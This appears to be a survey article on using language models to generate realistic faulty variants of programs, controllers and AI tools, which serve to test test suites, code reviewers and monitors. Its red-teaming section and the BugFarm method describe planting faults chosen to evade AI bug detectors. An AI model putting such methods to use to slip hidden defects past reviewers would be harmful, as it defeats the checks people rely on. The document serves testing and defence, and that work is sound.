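# Generating realistic defective variants of software and AI systems with language models for red-team testing

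## What is a defective variant, and what is it for?

A defective variant is a copy of a working system with some part changed so that the copy no longer does what it should. The system may be a computer program, a chip design, the controller of a machine, an AI agent or a trained model. Testers plant the fault deliberately, so they know where it is and can check whether a test suite, a code reviewer or an automatic safety check catches it. The practice began in software engineering in the 1970s, when people planted faults by hand or by fixed rules. Language models can now write the faulty code, which makes it easier to plant faults that look like an engineer's ordinary mistakes.

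### Why real failures are not enough

Testers usually can't judge a safety check by counting the real failures it missed. A failure leaves no record if the check misses it and nobody notices it later, and these unrecorded failures are the ones testers most want to count.

Collections of real bugs also leave out the ones nobody has found. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in large systems that run across many machines, contains only issues that developers have closed and linked to a fix. It also excludes bugs that required developers to restructure much of the code. Both rules make sense for a benchmark about diagnosis, since each bug needs a known cause, but they limit the collection to bugs that somebody has already noticed, understood and repaired.

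The labels are unreliable too. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, cite research showing that about 40% of the entries marked as bugs in issue trackers are actually requests for improvements or other changes. Newer collections still contain some wrong labels. *PROBE* (2026) lists 2,457 bugs in 20 open-source code repositories, each with a location and a suggested fix. When an AI agent with access to the repositories' history reviewed the list, it rejected 209 entries (8.5%), for instance because the code at the given location had no defect. The researchers then labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts. They rejected 12 entries and the agent rejected 17, with only 6 in common. The total number of bugs in the repositories is also unknown, so the researchers estimated it from the rate at which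 people fix bugs over time. A checker that reports a bug missing from such a list may be wrong, or it may have found a real bug that the maintainers haven't found yet.

In some fields, real faults are hard to collect at scale. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason for using artificial faults in deep learning.

Planting faults supplies the missing ground truth, because the tester knows how many faults there are and doesn't have to estimate. If a reviewer accepts six of twenty defective copies as correct, the miss rate on those copies is 30%. That rate may not hold for real faults, and much of the research on planted faults is about whether it does.

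### A payment tool and three variants

Suppose an AI agent pays bills through a small software tool with a daily limit. The tool allows a payment if the day's spending so far plus the new payment is at most the limit:

`spent + payment <= limit`

All amounts are non-negative whole numbers. A *variant* is a copy of this tool in which the text of some part is different. In the software-testing literature, it is called a *mutant*. The table shows how the original and three variants respond to three requests when the limit is 100.

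| Version | Rule | Spent 0, payment 20 | Spent 0, payment 120 | Spent 90, payment 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `spent + payment <= limit` | allows | refuses | refuses |
| Swapped | `payment + spent <= limit` | allows | refuses | refuses |
| Crashing | stops with an error on every call | crashes | crashes | crashes |
| Payment-only | `payment <= limit` | allows | refuses | **allows** |

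The swapped variant's text differs from the original's, but it behaves the same on every permitted input because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. This makes it an *equivalent variant*, with no fault for a test to expose.

A variant is *defective* if it breaks the intended behaviour on at least one permitted input. The crashing variant does so on every permitted input, so the first person to run it will notice.

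The payment-only variant is also defective, but it fails only when a payment within the limit would push total spending over it. With 90 already spent, the original refuses a payment of 20 and the variant allows it. An agent using the variant could make ten payments of 100 in a day. The faulty line also looks natural, because a programmer who mistook the limit for a cap on single payments would write it.

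If a test suite consists of only the first two requests in the table, it runs the tool's one line of logic, so it has full coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). A variant is *killed* if at least one test fails on it, and it *survives* if none does. This suite kills the crashing variant, but the payment-only variant survives. The *mutation score* is the share of non-equivalent variants that a suite kills, here one out of two. Adding the third request raises it to two out of two. If the tester mistakenly counted the swapped variant, which is equivalent, no test could raise the score above two out of three.

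Equivalent variants are easy to identify here but hard to identify in general. No algorithm can detect all of them, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable (Jia and Harman, *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, 2011). So when a variant survives, somebody has to find out whether the tests are too weak or the variant is harmless.

An *oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether behaviour is correct. In the table, the oracle is the original tool, but it could also be a list of expected answers or a simulator. Oracles can be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, uses as its example a short program that converts line endings between operating systems. The authors expected one variant of the program to fail on a file with mixed line endings, but the variant and the original gave the same output, which was wrong. One of the authors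 had been using the original regularly and believed it correct, and they found the fault only because they had picked the program as an example.

### From seeded errors to mutation testing

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with being the first to suggest planting errors in a program. The method was modeled on wildlife censuses, in which biologists estimate a fish population by releasing marked fish and counting how many appear in a later catch. Someone plants known errors in a program, and a tester who does not know about them searches for errors. The share of planted errors the tester finds is an estimate of the share of natural errors found.

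The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. The report started from "the rash assumption that basically the process works", and it noted a general impression that some errors turn up quickly while others are hard to find. Twenty years later, Zhu and colleagues (1997) surveyed methods for judging tests. They wrote that an advantage of error seeding is that it can measure any method of finding faults, including methods that never run the program. But they added that people had mostly planted the errors by hand, and that such errors are generally much easier to find than the ones already there.

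Mutation testing was an attempt to plant faults more systematically. Jia and Harman trace it to Richard Lipton's 1971 student paper. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) is the founding publication. The tester makes many copies of a program with one small change each, rather than hiding several errors in one program, and runs the tests on every copy. Fixed rules, called mutation operators, produce the changes. For example, a rule may replace `<=` with `<`, replace a variable with a constant, or delete a statement. Mothra, an early system for Fortran, had 22 such rules.

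The method relies on two hypotheses from 1978 to connect small changes like these to the errors programmers really make. The first, the *competent-programmer hypothesis*, is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one. The second, the *coupling effect*, is that tests that expose all simple errors also expose most complex ones.

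In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) use the first hypothesis, the competent-programmer hypothesis, to show when passing a set of tests implies that a program is correct. Suppose a program P passes all its tests, and the tests kill every program in P's neighbourhood that is not equivalent to P. If P were wrong, the hypothesis implies that the neighbourhood would contain a correct program Q. Q would not be equivalent to P, so the two would give different results on some test. But P gives the right answer on every test, and so would Q, so they cannot differ on any test and P must be correct. In the payment tool example, if the engineer had written the payment-only rule by mistake, the correct rule would be one of its neighbours, and the mistaken tool would fail any test that distinguished the two.

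The conclusion is conditional. Either the program is correct, or it was never close to correct in the first place.

A full neighbourhood contains far too many programs to run, but the coupling effect lets the tester use only the variants with a single change. Budd and colleagues proved that these variants are enough for one narrow class of programs, decision tables, which list what to do under each combination of yes-or-no conditions. A table with *n* conditions and *m* rules has at most 2*nm* variants of the kind they used, so at most 2*nm* tests can replace trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Their proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions. Without that requirement it fails, and they gave two tables that behave differently but produce the same results on a test suite that kills every single-change variant of the first.

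The support for ordinary programs is empirical. Jia and Harman report experiments by Offutt in which tests written to kill all single-change variants of small programs also killed over 99% of the variants with two or three changes. Zhu and colleagues did not dispute the result but objected that a variant with two mechanical changes may have little in common with a complex human error.

The evidence on the competent-programmer hypothesis is more mixed. Stein and colleagues describe two early studies, each of faults from a single project. One classed about 20% of the bugs as simple, and the other about 85%. A later analysis of more than 4,000 open-source projects found that most real bugs differed considerably from the corrected code. Stein and colleagues think that analysis overstated the difference, partly because of the mislabelled issues and partly because programmers often mix unrelated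 edits into a bug fix. They also reject its assumption that, if the hypothesis is true, one mechanical change should be enough to recreate a bug. In their own study of 397 repaired bugs from five Java projects, they searched for chains of rule-based changes that would turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. They concluded that the programmers had been close to correct, but that the usual rules could not reliably recreate their bugs. The rules mainly lacked a way to add new method calls and blocks of code.

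That result supports complaints others had made about rule-based variants. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) cites earlier work in which these variants were unlike real faults and missed important classes of them, and proposes deriving new rules from a project's past bugs. Degiovanni and Papadakis (2022), in *μBERT*, object that fixed rules produce code no competent programmer would write, and that such code often crashes or loops forever. They instead hid a piece of the program and had a language model fill it in. Meta (2025), writing about its own testing tool, adds that general rules don't account for what a particular program is for. Rule-based changes also tend to be tiny. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, found that almost 70% of the variants from Major, a widely used rule-based tool for Java, were a single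 edit away from the original.

Some small changes are hard to catch, though. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) distinguishes trivial mutants, which a testing tool can kill without targeting them, from stubborn mutants, which survive even when tests run the changed code. The payment-only variant is a stubborn mutant for the two-request suite.

### Red-teaming with a broken system

Red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find out where they fail. In AI it most often means writing hostile prompts, such as a message that tries to persuade the payment agent to exceed its limit. The payment tool works as intended in such a test, and the tester wants to know whether an outsider can get the agent to misbehave.

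Here the word has a different sense. The tester supplies a payment tool that is already broken, and the attack targets whatever should have kept it out of use: the test suite, the engineer or AI model that reviews the code, or the monitor that watches transactions. Nobody needs to deceive the agent, which could make an ordinary request for 20. The attack tests whether any of these checks would reveal that the tool should have refused the request.

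Meta uses planted faults to guard against privacy faults. An engineer describes a concern in plain words, such as messages reaching the wrong people. A language model then writes variants of Meta's code that contain such a fault, and Meta's system generates tests that catch them. Those tests stay in place to catch the same mistake if a later change introduces it.

### What a useful variant needs

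A variant has to meet three demands before a result on it is worth much.

A defective variant must be *plausible*. *Fault-Based Testing* calls a variant useful only if it behaves differently from the original on at most a small part of the tests, which rules out the crashing tool. How much more plausible a variant must be depends on how it will be checked. Replacing a variable with a constant can turn the payment rule into `0 + payment <= limit`, which behaves exactly like the payment-only variant. Both get the same test results, because tests depend only on what the code does, but a human reviewer would notice the pointless zero.

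A defective variant must fail on an input that the system is supposed to handle. A payment tool that goes wrong only for negative amounts is not defective if negative amounts can never reach it. If a tester mistakes a working variant for a defective one, the score will be wrong, because a reviewer who correctly accepts the variant will be recorded as missing a defect.

A variant must also be *informative about real failures*. It can be plausible and truly broken and still be easier to catch than the faults that occur in ordinary work. This happened in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where twelve AI models reviewed chip designs. They missed 9 of 504 faults made by single mechanical changes, but 28 of 504 faults in language-model-written versions of the same designs. A tester using only the mechanical faults would have estimated a miss rate below 2%, although the rate on the other faults was above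 5%.

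## How does filling in a chosen spot in a program produce a fault?

A language model can produce a fault through *infilling*, a task it learned in training. Someone removes a small piece of a working program, and the model predicts the missing piece from the code before and after it. The model often restores the original text. When it writes something else, the resulting variant looks like ordinary code but may be wrong.

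The code a model fills in may be wrong because the model has learned what programmers usually write, which doesn't determine what a particular program is supposed to do. The payment-only rule, for example, also fits the surrounding code.

### The chance of a wrong filling

Language models process code as *tokens*, which are roughly the names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks in it. Suppose a program consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and someone hides the token *t*ₘ. A *masked language model* gives each possible replacement *r* a probability that depends on the code on both sides of the gap:

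*P*(*r* | *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ₋₁, *t*ₘ₊₁, …, *t*ₙ)

Training hides tokens in a large collection of code and adjusts the model to lower the average of −log *P*(*t*ₘ | …), which raises the probability of what the programmer wrote. The probabilities of all replacements add up to 1, and when several tokens suit the context, each gets a share.

In the payment tool, suppose someone hides the whole expression to the left of `<=`. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

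| Filling | Probability | Share once the original is excluded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `spent + payment` | 0.80 | none | original |
| `payment + spent` | 0.05 | 25% | equivalent |
| `payment` | 0.10 | 50% | defective |
| text that does not compile | 0.05 | 25% | invalid |

The original filling produces no fault, so the generator rejects it and divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.20. This raises the payment-only rule's probability from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. The generator in *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) likewise sets the original token's probability to zero and rescales the others, because a model that predicts code better also restores the original more often.

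A compiler automatically rejects the invalid quarter. Two thirds of the rest are defective and one third are equivalent, and telling them apart takes much more work. The percentages are the chances of getting each filling in a random draw, so a hundred draws would give about fifty copies of the same payment-only fault. Some generators avoid this repetition by taking each of the model's few most probable fillings once.

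### Early systems that replaced single tokens

Richter and Wehrheim wanted training data for bug detectors. Earlier detectors had learned from random swaps, which rarely resemble real mistakes. In one real Java bug, a programmer used the variable `p1` instead of `p2`. A random swap had less than a 15% chance of recreating that bug, because it was as likely to pick a variable of the wrong type. A model that considers the context can favour `p1`.

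The generator and the detector learn together. The detector receives half of the code unchanged and the other half after the generator has replaced a token in it. Early in training, the replacements are almost random and easy to spot, but they become harder to spot as the generator learns which tokens suit which contexts. The method covers only bugs that a programmer could fix by replacing one token, such as a wrong operator, variable or function name.

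Richter and Wehrheim then tested detectors of the same design on real bugs. A detector trained on random variable swaps located 18% of the real wrong-variable bugs, and one trained only on the language model's replacements located 33%. For wrong operators, the figures were 36% and 43%. On artificial variable swaps, the detector trained on such swaps did better, locating 85% compared with 49% for the other. The results on real bugs are indirect evidence that the model's replacements were closer to real mistakes, though both detectors still missed most of the real bugs.

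µBERT, the tool that Degiovanni and Papadakis introduced in 2022, uses infilling to test test suites. It relies on CodeBERT, a masked language model trained on more than 6.4 million programs. µBERT goes through a Java program and hides one element at a time, such as an operator, a number, a variable or a method name. CodeBERT receives up to 512 tokens of surrounding code and returns its five most probable fillings. µBERT then discards any filling that repeats the original, duplicates another filling or does not compile. Degiovanni and Papadakis give these examples:

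| Original code | Hidden part | CodeBERT's five fillings | Variants that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `year % 4` | operator | `%` (twice), `/` (twice), `-` | `year / 4`, `year - 4` |
| `year % 4` | number | `4`, `100`, `400`, `10`, `2` | the last four |
| `--i` | operator | `++` (twice), `--` (twice), `!` | `++i` |
| `children.add(c)` | method name | `add`, `addAll`, `push`, `remove`, `added` | `push`, `remove` |
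| `arr[mid-1]` | whole index | `0`, `n`, `mid`, `1`, `low` | all five |

The first two rows come from a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year counts if it is divisible by 4 and is either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. The model probably suggests 100 and 400 as replacements for the 4 because they already appear in the function. Both replacements produce the same behavior: the function accepts only years divisible by 400. Any test with an ordinary leap year such as 2024 catches both. Replacing the 4 with 2 is much harder to catch, because the function still gives the right answer for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It fails only on even years that are not divisible by 4, such as 2022.

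Some real faults involve more than one token, so *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) adds a second kind of change. µBERT joins a second condition to an existing one with "and" or "or". The added condition comes from elsewhere in the same class or compares two variables of the same type. µBERT then hides a token in the longer condition, and CodeBERT fills it in. In a method that simplifies fractions, for instance, this turned a check for a zero numerator into one that also accepts almost every other numerator.

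The fillings depend heavily on the surrounding code. When Khanfir and colleagues reran µBERT on five bugs with 10 tokens of context instead of 512, fewer fillings compiled, and CodeBERT stopped producing changes specific to the program, such as replacing one method call with another.

### How µBERT compared with fixed rules

Khanfir and colleagues evaluated µBERT on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their repairs. They made variants of each repaired program and simulated a tester who writes tests to kill them. The tester picks a variant, selects an existing test that kills it, drops any other variants that test kills, and repeats the process with those that remain. If no existing test kills a variant, the tester treats it as equivalent to the repaired program. A bug counts as found if one of the selected tests fails on the original buggy program. The researchers ran the simulation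 100 times per bug.

In tests on 689 faulty program versions, the simulated tester found a bug in about 85% of runs on average with the added conditions, over 9% more than without them.

The comparison with PiTest, a widely used rule-based tool, covered the 457 bugs on which both tools worked. When the tester examined equal numbers of variants from each tool, µBERT's detection score was 16.5% higher than PiTest's with its default rules, but only 5.6% higher than PiTest's with its full set of standard rules. µBERT found 47 bugs that no version of PiTest found, and missed 13 that the full rule set found.

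Those counts include any bug found in at least one of the 100 runs. When Khanfir and colleagues counted only bugs found in at least 90 runs, µBERT found 50 that the full rule set missed, and the full rule set found 59 that µBERT missed. So µBERT found more bugs overall, but the fixed rules were at least as dependable on the bugs they could find. A tester would gain more from using both than from replacing one with the other.

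### Asking a chat model for a buggy filling

CodeBERT can only fill a gap with code it predicts as likely, and users can't instruct it to insert a fault. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) generates variants of JavaScript and TypeScript programs with a chat model, which can follow such an instruction.

Their tool finds places where a change is likely to affect what the program does: the conditions of branches and loops, the parts of a loop header, and the parts of a function call. It replaces one of these with a placeholder and sends the model up to 200 lines of surrounding code, along with the original fragment and a request for three buggy replacements that behave differently, each with a short explanation. The tool discards replacements that are syntactically invalid, repeat the original or duplicate one another, and then runs the program's tests on the rest.

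In the payment tool, LLMorpheus could hide the whole condition `spent + payment <= limit` and have the language model fill the gap with `payment <= limit`. µBERT's ordinary one-token changes can't make this change, but they can produce the clumsier `0 + payment <= limit`.

A folder-compression library in the study once requested write access to a folder when it needed only read access. StrykerJS, a rule-based tool for JavaScript, has no rule that would produce such a mistake. LLMorpheus generated a change from read access to write access on the same line, and a similar change elsewhere in the file.

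Tip and colleagues ran the tool on 13 software packages, mainly with CodeLlama-34B, an open model from 2023. The model returned 9,967 candidate fillings, of which 29% were syntactically invalid. Removing these and applying the other filters left 6,712 variants. The packages' tests killed 3,237 of them, 3,155 survived, and the other 320 timed out. Some survivors are harmless because a model that can rewrite a whole expression sometimes produces one that behaves the same as the original. The researchers judged 20% of the survivors they examined to be equivalent to the original code, compared with 5% for StrykerJS.

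They also varied the prompt to see which parts mattered:

| Prompt | Variants |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 6,712 |
| General instructions instead of a mutation expert's role | 6,629 |
| No suggestions about what to change | 6,442 |
| No explanations requested | 6,305 |
| One filling requested instead of three | 2,333 |
| Only a request to fill the gap | 1,326 |

Telling the model that it was an expert made almost no difference. Asking the model only to fill in the chosen spot produced far fewer variants, and they were less similar to the code they replaced. In one, the model replaced a true-or-false constant with a large block of code.

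Randomness in the model's answers makes a test harder to repeat. At the lowest setting of the model's *temperature*, which controls how much its answers vary, 97% of the distinct variants of one package appeared in all five runs. At a temperature of 1.0, only 17 of 4,200 did. Newer models in the study varied considerably even at the lowest setting. A tester comparing two reviewers should therefore save the variants and give both reviewers the same ones.

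To test whether the method could recreate real faults, Tip and colleagues took 40 repaired bugs and placed the gaps near each repair. LLMorpheus reproduced the exact faulty code for 10 of them, and for another 26 it produced a different change that caused the same test failures. For 35 of the 40, the repair was a kind of change that conventional rules don't make. But the researchers had chosen only bugs with repairs of at most three lines. The result shows that the model can write a realistic fault once somebody has found the spot, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so across a whole program.

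Running the variants is also risky. The researchers left out one file-handling library because its variants were corrupting the file system of the computer that ran them.

### Choosing lines that a model pays little attention to

µBERT and LLMorpheus choose a spot by the type of code that stands there. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, choose it by how a code model processes the program. Their tool, BugFarm, is meant to produce faults that AI bug detectors miss.

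When a code model processes a token, it computes *attention weights*, which set how much each of the other tokens contributes to the result. BugFarm averages these weights across the model to get one number per token. It then ranks the statements in a method by the share of their tokens that have low weights, and selects the 10% that receive the least attention. It gives a chat model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) the whole method and tells it to insert bugs by changing only those statements. BugFarm then checks that the reply is valid code, measures attention again, and keeps the variant only if the changed statements are still among those that receive the least attention.

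A change in these places should barely alter the model's internal representation of the code, so a detector built on that model has little evidence of the fault. BugFarm's variants can also change more than one statement. In samples of 200 confirmed bugs per method, 187 of µBERT's changed a single statement, compared with 92 to 125 of BugFarm's, depending on which code model supplied the attention weights.

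Ibrahimzada and colleagues trained detectors on one tool's faults and tested them on another's. The widest gap was for a detector that missed 59% of BugFarm's faults and 42% of µBERT's. The gaps were much smaller for detectors trained on real bugs. One missed 68% of BugFarm's faults and 64% of µBERT's, and another missed 39% of both. But these detectors were barely better than guessing on any of the artificial faults, so their results are weak evidence of how a good detector would do. The difference was clearer with an automatic repair tool, which fixed 49% of µBERT's faults and 28% to 29% of BugFarm's.

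A fault that is hard for a code model to detect can still be obvious to a person. In the example that Ibrahimzada and colleagues use to introduce BugFarm, a method creates a collection, fills it and returns it. BugFarm's version sets the collection to null, meaning no object, and then returns null. Almost any test of the method or a quick reading would expose this. The researchers do not claim that their faults resemble real ones or are hard for tests to catch. A tester could use BugFarm to attack an AI reviewer, but the miss rate would be for faults chosen to be hard for that kind of model to detect. BugFarm also needs access to the model's internal weights, so it cannot be used directly on closed models.

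### Infilling a controller model

Infilling also works on systems drawn as diagrams rather than written as text. Engineers often design controllers for cars, aircraft and industrial plants in Simulink, a program for drawing diagrams of connected blocks. Each block performs an operation or passes on a signal, and its settings determine the details. *Simulink Mutation Testing using CodeBERT* (Zhang, Ghobari and colleagues, 2025) turns these diagrams into text so that a language model can fill gaps in them.

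BERTiMuS writes out the type and settings of each block in a Simulink model as text, leaving out the diagram's appearance. CodeBERT had been trained on program code, so the researchers trained it further on the text of 2,611 Simulink models. BERTiMuS then hides one setting at a time and takes CodeBERT's three most probable fillings that differ from the original. About 80% of the resulting variants compiled.

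One of the test systems controls the flow of liquid into and out of two tanks, using one label for the low safety level and another for the high. When BERTiMuS hid either label, CodeBERT predicted the other. Either replacement makes the controller read the wrong safety level, but the diagram still compiles because both labels exist and have the same type. An engineer could easily make the same mistake by picking the wrong entry from a list.

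Zhang and colleagues compared BERTiMuS with FIM, a rule-based tool for Simulink, on five models from industrial benchmarks. The models included an autopilot, an automatic transmission and an aircraft elevator controller, and ranged from 57 to 825 blocks. BERTiMuS produced 387 compilable variants and FIM produced 594. For each tool, the researchers selected a small set of tests that killed as many of its variants as possible. They then counted the other tool's variants that those tests missed.

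They used two definitions of a kill. Under the usual one, a test kills a variant if the variant's output differs from the original's. Under the stricter one, the variant must also violate a written requirement that the original satisfies. The stricter definition is closer to what makes a variant defective, because a controller can produce slightly different numbers and still work correctly.

| Definition of a kill | FIM variants missed by tests chosen with BERTiMuS | BERTiMuS variants missed by tests chosen with FIM |
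|---|---|---|
| Output differs | 193 | 117 |
| Requirement violated | 61 | 128 |

FIM did better when any change in output counted. When the change had to break a requirement, BERTiMuS did better, even though it had 9 selected tests on average and FIM had 14. The result may not hold for controllers in general, because there were only five models and two of them had no more than two written requirements.

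All 387 BERTiMuS variants fit ten fault patterns that earlier work had already described. The language model's contribution was to choose a filling that made sense in the diagram, which would otherwise take many hand-written rules. BERTiMuS can't change the connections between blocks, so it can't produce a controller with a sensor wired to the wrong input.

### Size, control and cost

The methods differ in how much they change and in how far a tester can steer them.

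| Method | What it changes | What the tester can control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMutants | one token | whether to replace an operator, a variable or a function name |
| µBERT | one token, or a condition with another added | the type of code to hide |
| LLMorpheus | one expression or loop header | the spot and the wording of the request |
| BugFarm | one or more statements in a method | the number of statements and the model whose attention guides the choice |
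| BERTiMuS | one setting of a block | which settings to hide |

Small changes make the fault easy to locate, and a tester needs its location to score a reviewer. The tester has less control over the kind of fault. A masked model fills the spot with probable code, so a tester who wants a variant that ignores past spending has to generate many variants and look for one that does. A tester could request that fault directly in LLMorpheus's prompt, although Tip and colleagues used only general suggestions, such as changing an operator or a constant.

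Generating variants takes little time or money. LLMorpheus cost at most $3.62 for all 13 packages, at the prices of the time. BugFarm took about 9 seconds per method and $0.0004 per variant. µBERT took 28 seconds per method on the same computer, but produced about eleven times as many valid variants from the same projects. Checking variants takes much longer. Ibrahimzada and colleagues used around 60,000 hours of processor time to run tests on 1.9 million variants from three tools, or nearly two minutes per variant. Most of these figures come from separate experiments on different code, but Wang and colleagues compared several of the methods on the same 851 real bugs.

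### Faults that infilling leaves out

Infilling is poorly suited to omissions. The payment-only rule is a small omission that drops `spent +` from an expression, but programmers also forget whole checks. Suppose the payment tool had a separate line that refused payments from frozen accounts. LLMorpheus could disable the check by replacing its condition with `false`, and the tool would then behave in tests as if the programmer had forgotten the line. But a reviewer could notice the change because a condition that is always false looks strange, and a forgotten line would leave no such clue. The miss rate on such variants would therefore probably understate how often reviewers miss real omissions.

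Infilling also cannot produce faults spread over several files. LLMorpheus makes exactly one change per variant, CodeBERT can process only 512 tokens at once, and BugFarm keeps its changes within a single method. One change can still make two files inconsistent, for example if the code that records payments starts storing amounts in cents while the payment rule still uses dollars. But a real misunderstanding often affects more of the code. An engineer who believed that the limit applied to single payments might have named the variable `payment_limit`, written a matching error message and tested only single payments. In an infilled variant, the names, messages and tests around the faulty rule still describe a daily limit, and a careful reviewer can notice the contradiction.

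## How do whole-function rewriting, coding agents and trained generators produce faults?

A language model that writes a whole function or works on a whole project can produce faults that infilling leaves out, such as a forgotten check or a misunderstanding that affects several files. Testers can ask the model to break the code, which produces a *requested fault*, or give it ordinary programming work and keep the result if it is wrong, which produces an *unintended fault*.

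For the payment tool, a tester could show a model the working rule and ask for a subtle error. To get an unintended fault, the tester would instead delete the rule, leave a short description such as "checks a payment against the limit", and ask the model to write the code again. A model that misunderstood the limit could write the payment-only rule while trying to get it right. Most real faults also arise from attempts to write correct code, so unintended faults are arguably more realistic. They also tend to cost more, because the tester pays for the attempts that turn out correct.

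### Faults on request

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used both approaches on the same code to create practice tasks for *coding agents*, which are models that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. They made variants of 128 Python projects by several methods and kept those that caused at least one previously passing test to fail. This produced 50,137 variants for a total of about $1,360.

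| Method | How it makes a variant | Share that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | a model plants an error in a function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | a model rewrites a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 |
| PR Mirror | a model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 |
| Procedural | fixed rules alter the code | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 5 |

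LM Modify simply prompts a language model to introduce a fault. About 56% of attempts broke a test, and each variant that did so cost about 0.7 cents. Some of the other attempts were also faulty, but they changed code that the projects' tests barely cover. Someone building practice tasks can discard those, but a red-teamer may want them most, because only a reviewer can catch a fault that the existing tests miss.

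Another way to plant a fault is to change the description from which a program is written. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis start with a plain-English description of a function. They hide one word at a time, have a masked language model fill the gap, and give the altered description to GPT-3.5, which writes a program to match. One description asked for a function that sorts the values at even positions in a list and leaves the rest unchanged. When the masked model replaced one "even" with "odd", GPT-3.5 wrote a program that sorted the values at odd positions instead. The program also put the sorted values at the end of the list rather than back in the odd positions, which the altered word doesn't explain.

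Changing "daily limit" to "payment limit" in the payment tool's description could produce a function whose rule, variable names and error message all use the wrong limit. In an infilled variant, these would not all match.

Hamidi and colleagues generated 2,357 programs this way for 29 small Java problems. About 91% compiled, and 1,524 (65%) failed at least one test. µBERT, the infilling tool, made 3,608 variants of the same programs, of which 879 (24%) failed a test. Programs generated from altered descriptions differed from the original by 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for µBERT. Their faults weren't subtler, however, as the programs that failed any test failed 47% of the tests on average, compared with 40% for µBERT. The yields of failing programs are probably inflated, because the researchers kept only problems on which every method produced at least five variants that failed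 a test.

A model that plants a fault on request sometimes labels it. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from DebugBench, a collection of bugs planted by GPT-4. One program had the comment "Here is the bug", and another stored a string announcing that a bug had been introduced. The paper doesn't report how common such labels are. It also found that 832 of the collection's 1,414 buggy Python programs could not be parsed. A reviewer could reject a labelled variant without understanding the code, so labelled variants make the miss rate look too low. Testers can search for the word "bug" and delete what they find, but that won't remove less obvious patterns in the generator's output.

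Szalontai and colleagues prompted models, mostly small open ones, to write bugs, but the bugs were often simple and easy to notice. Models trained to return the whole program with a bug added often returned it unchanged. So the researchers trained a model to write only a *diff*, a list of the lines to remove and add.

The training data came from Project CodeNet, a collection of nearly 14 million answers to programming problems, written by people, with a record of which were accepted. The researchers paired accepted and rejected answers by the same person to the same problem, and kept pairs that were at least 70% similar. Further filters removed large rewrites and edits that only reordered the same characters, such as `a+b` becoming `b+a`. That left 10,310 examples, each pairing a correct program with the diff that turns it into the same person's failed attempt.

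The trained model then produced ten diffs for each of 3,438 short Python programs. The researchers removed duplicates, heavily altered programs, and variants that failed to parse or passed every test. This left 12,629 variants, or about 37%. The median variant differed from the original by three lines.

Training on human examples makes giveaways unlikely, since people don't label their own mistakes. But the filters kept only diffs that both added and removed lines, which excluded cases where a person had simply forgotten a line. Some of the generated diffs only delete code, although none of the human examples did.

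### Faults that nobody asked for

SWE-smith's LM Rewrite gives the model a function's header and description and asks it to write the function, without mentioning bugs. Only 35% of the rewrites broke a test, and each attempt cost about ten times as much as an attempt with LM Modify. A usable variant therefore cost about 11 cents, some 16 times as much as one from LM Modify.

The rewrites also make it harder to score a reviewer. A rewrite typically changes 24 lines, most of which may be fine, while an LM Modify variant typically changes three, with the fault among them. The tester knows which function in a rewrite is wrong, but must find the faulty line to tell whether a reviewer who objects to the function has found the real problem.

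Yang and colleagues tested whether the extra cost buys better training material. They had a strong model try to repair 1,000 variants of each type, then trained separate small models on 507 successful repairs per type. They tested these models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked. The model trained on LM Rewrite faults resolved 8.8%, the one trained on LM Modify faults 5.7%, and the one trained on rule-based changes 8.6%, with margins of error between 1.5 and 1.8 points. LM Rewrite's lead over LM Modify is weak evidence that unintended faults make better training material, because rule-based changes are not natural either way and did almost as well.

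*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset from unintended faults. Its tool removes the body of a function, or of every method in a class, but leaves the names, documentation and rest of the file. It picks which code to remove at random or favours code that many tests run. A 32-billion-parameter open model then writes the missing code. The tool made 21,804 variants from 35 versions of seven Python projects, and 9,459 of them (43%) compiled and failed a test.

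One example comes from a class that converts data to and from Base64, a text format. The original code catches errors caused by invalid data. The model left out this error handling in one rewrite and called a similar library function with slightly different output in another.

The generator doesn't need to be large if it can write valid code. Pham and colleagues tested smaller models and found that 9% of the variants from a 0.5-billion-parameter model were usable, compared with 57% from a 3-billion-parameter model and 58% from a 14-billion-parameter one.

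They also asked 11 people with Python experience to tell the dataset's bugs from real ones. In 377 judgments, the participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They judged 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones to be real. The participants saw a code snippet, its repair, the error log and a short AI-written description, so the study is weak evidence of whether the bugs would pass for real ones in a full code review.

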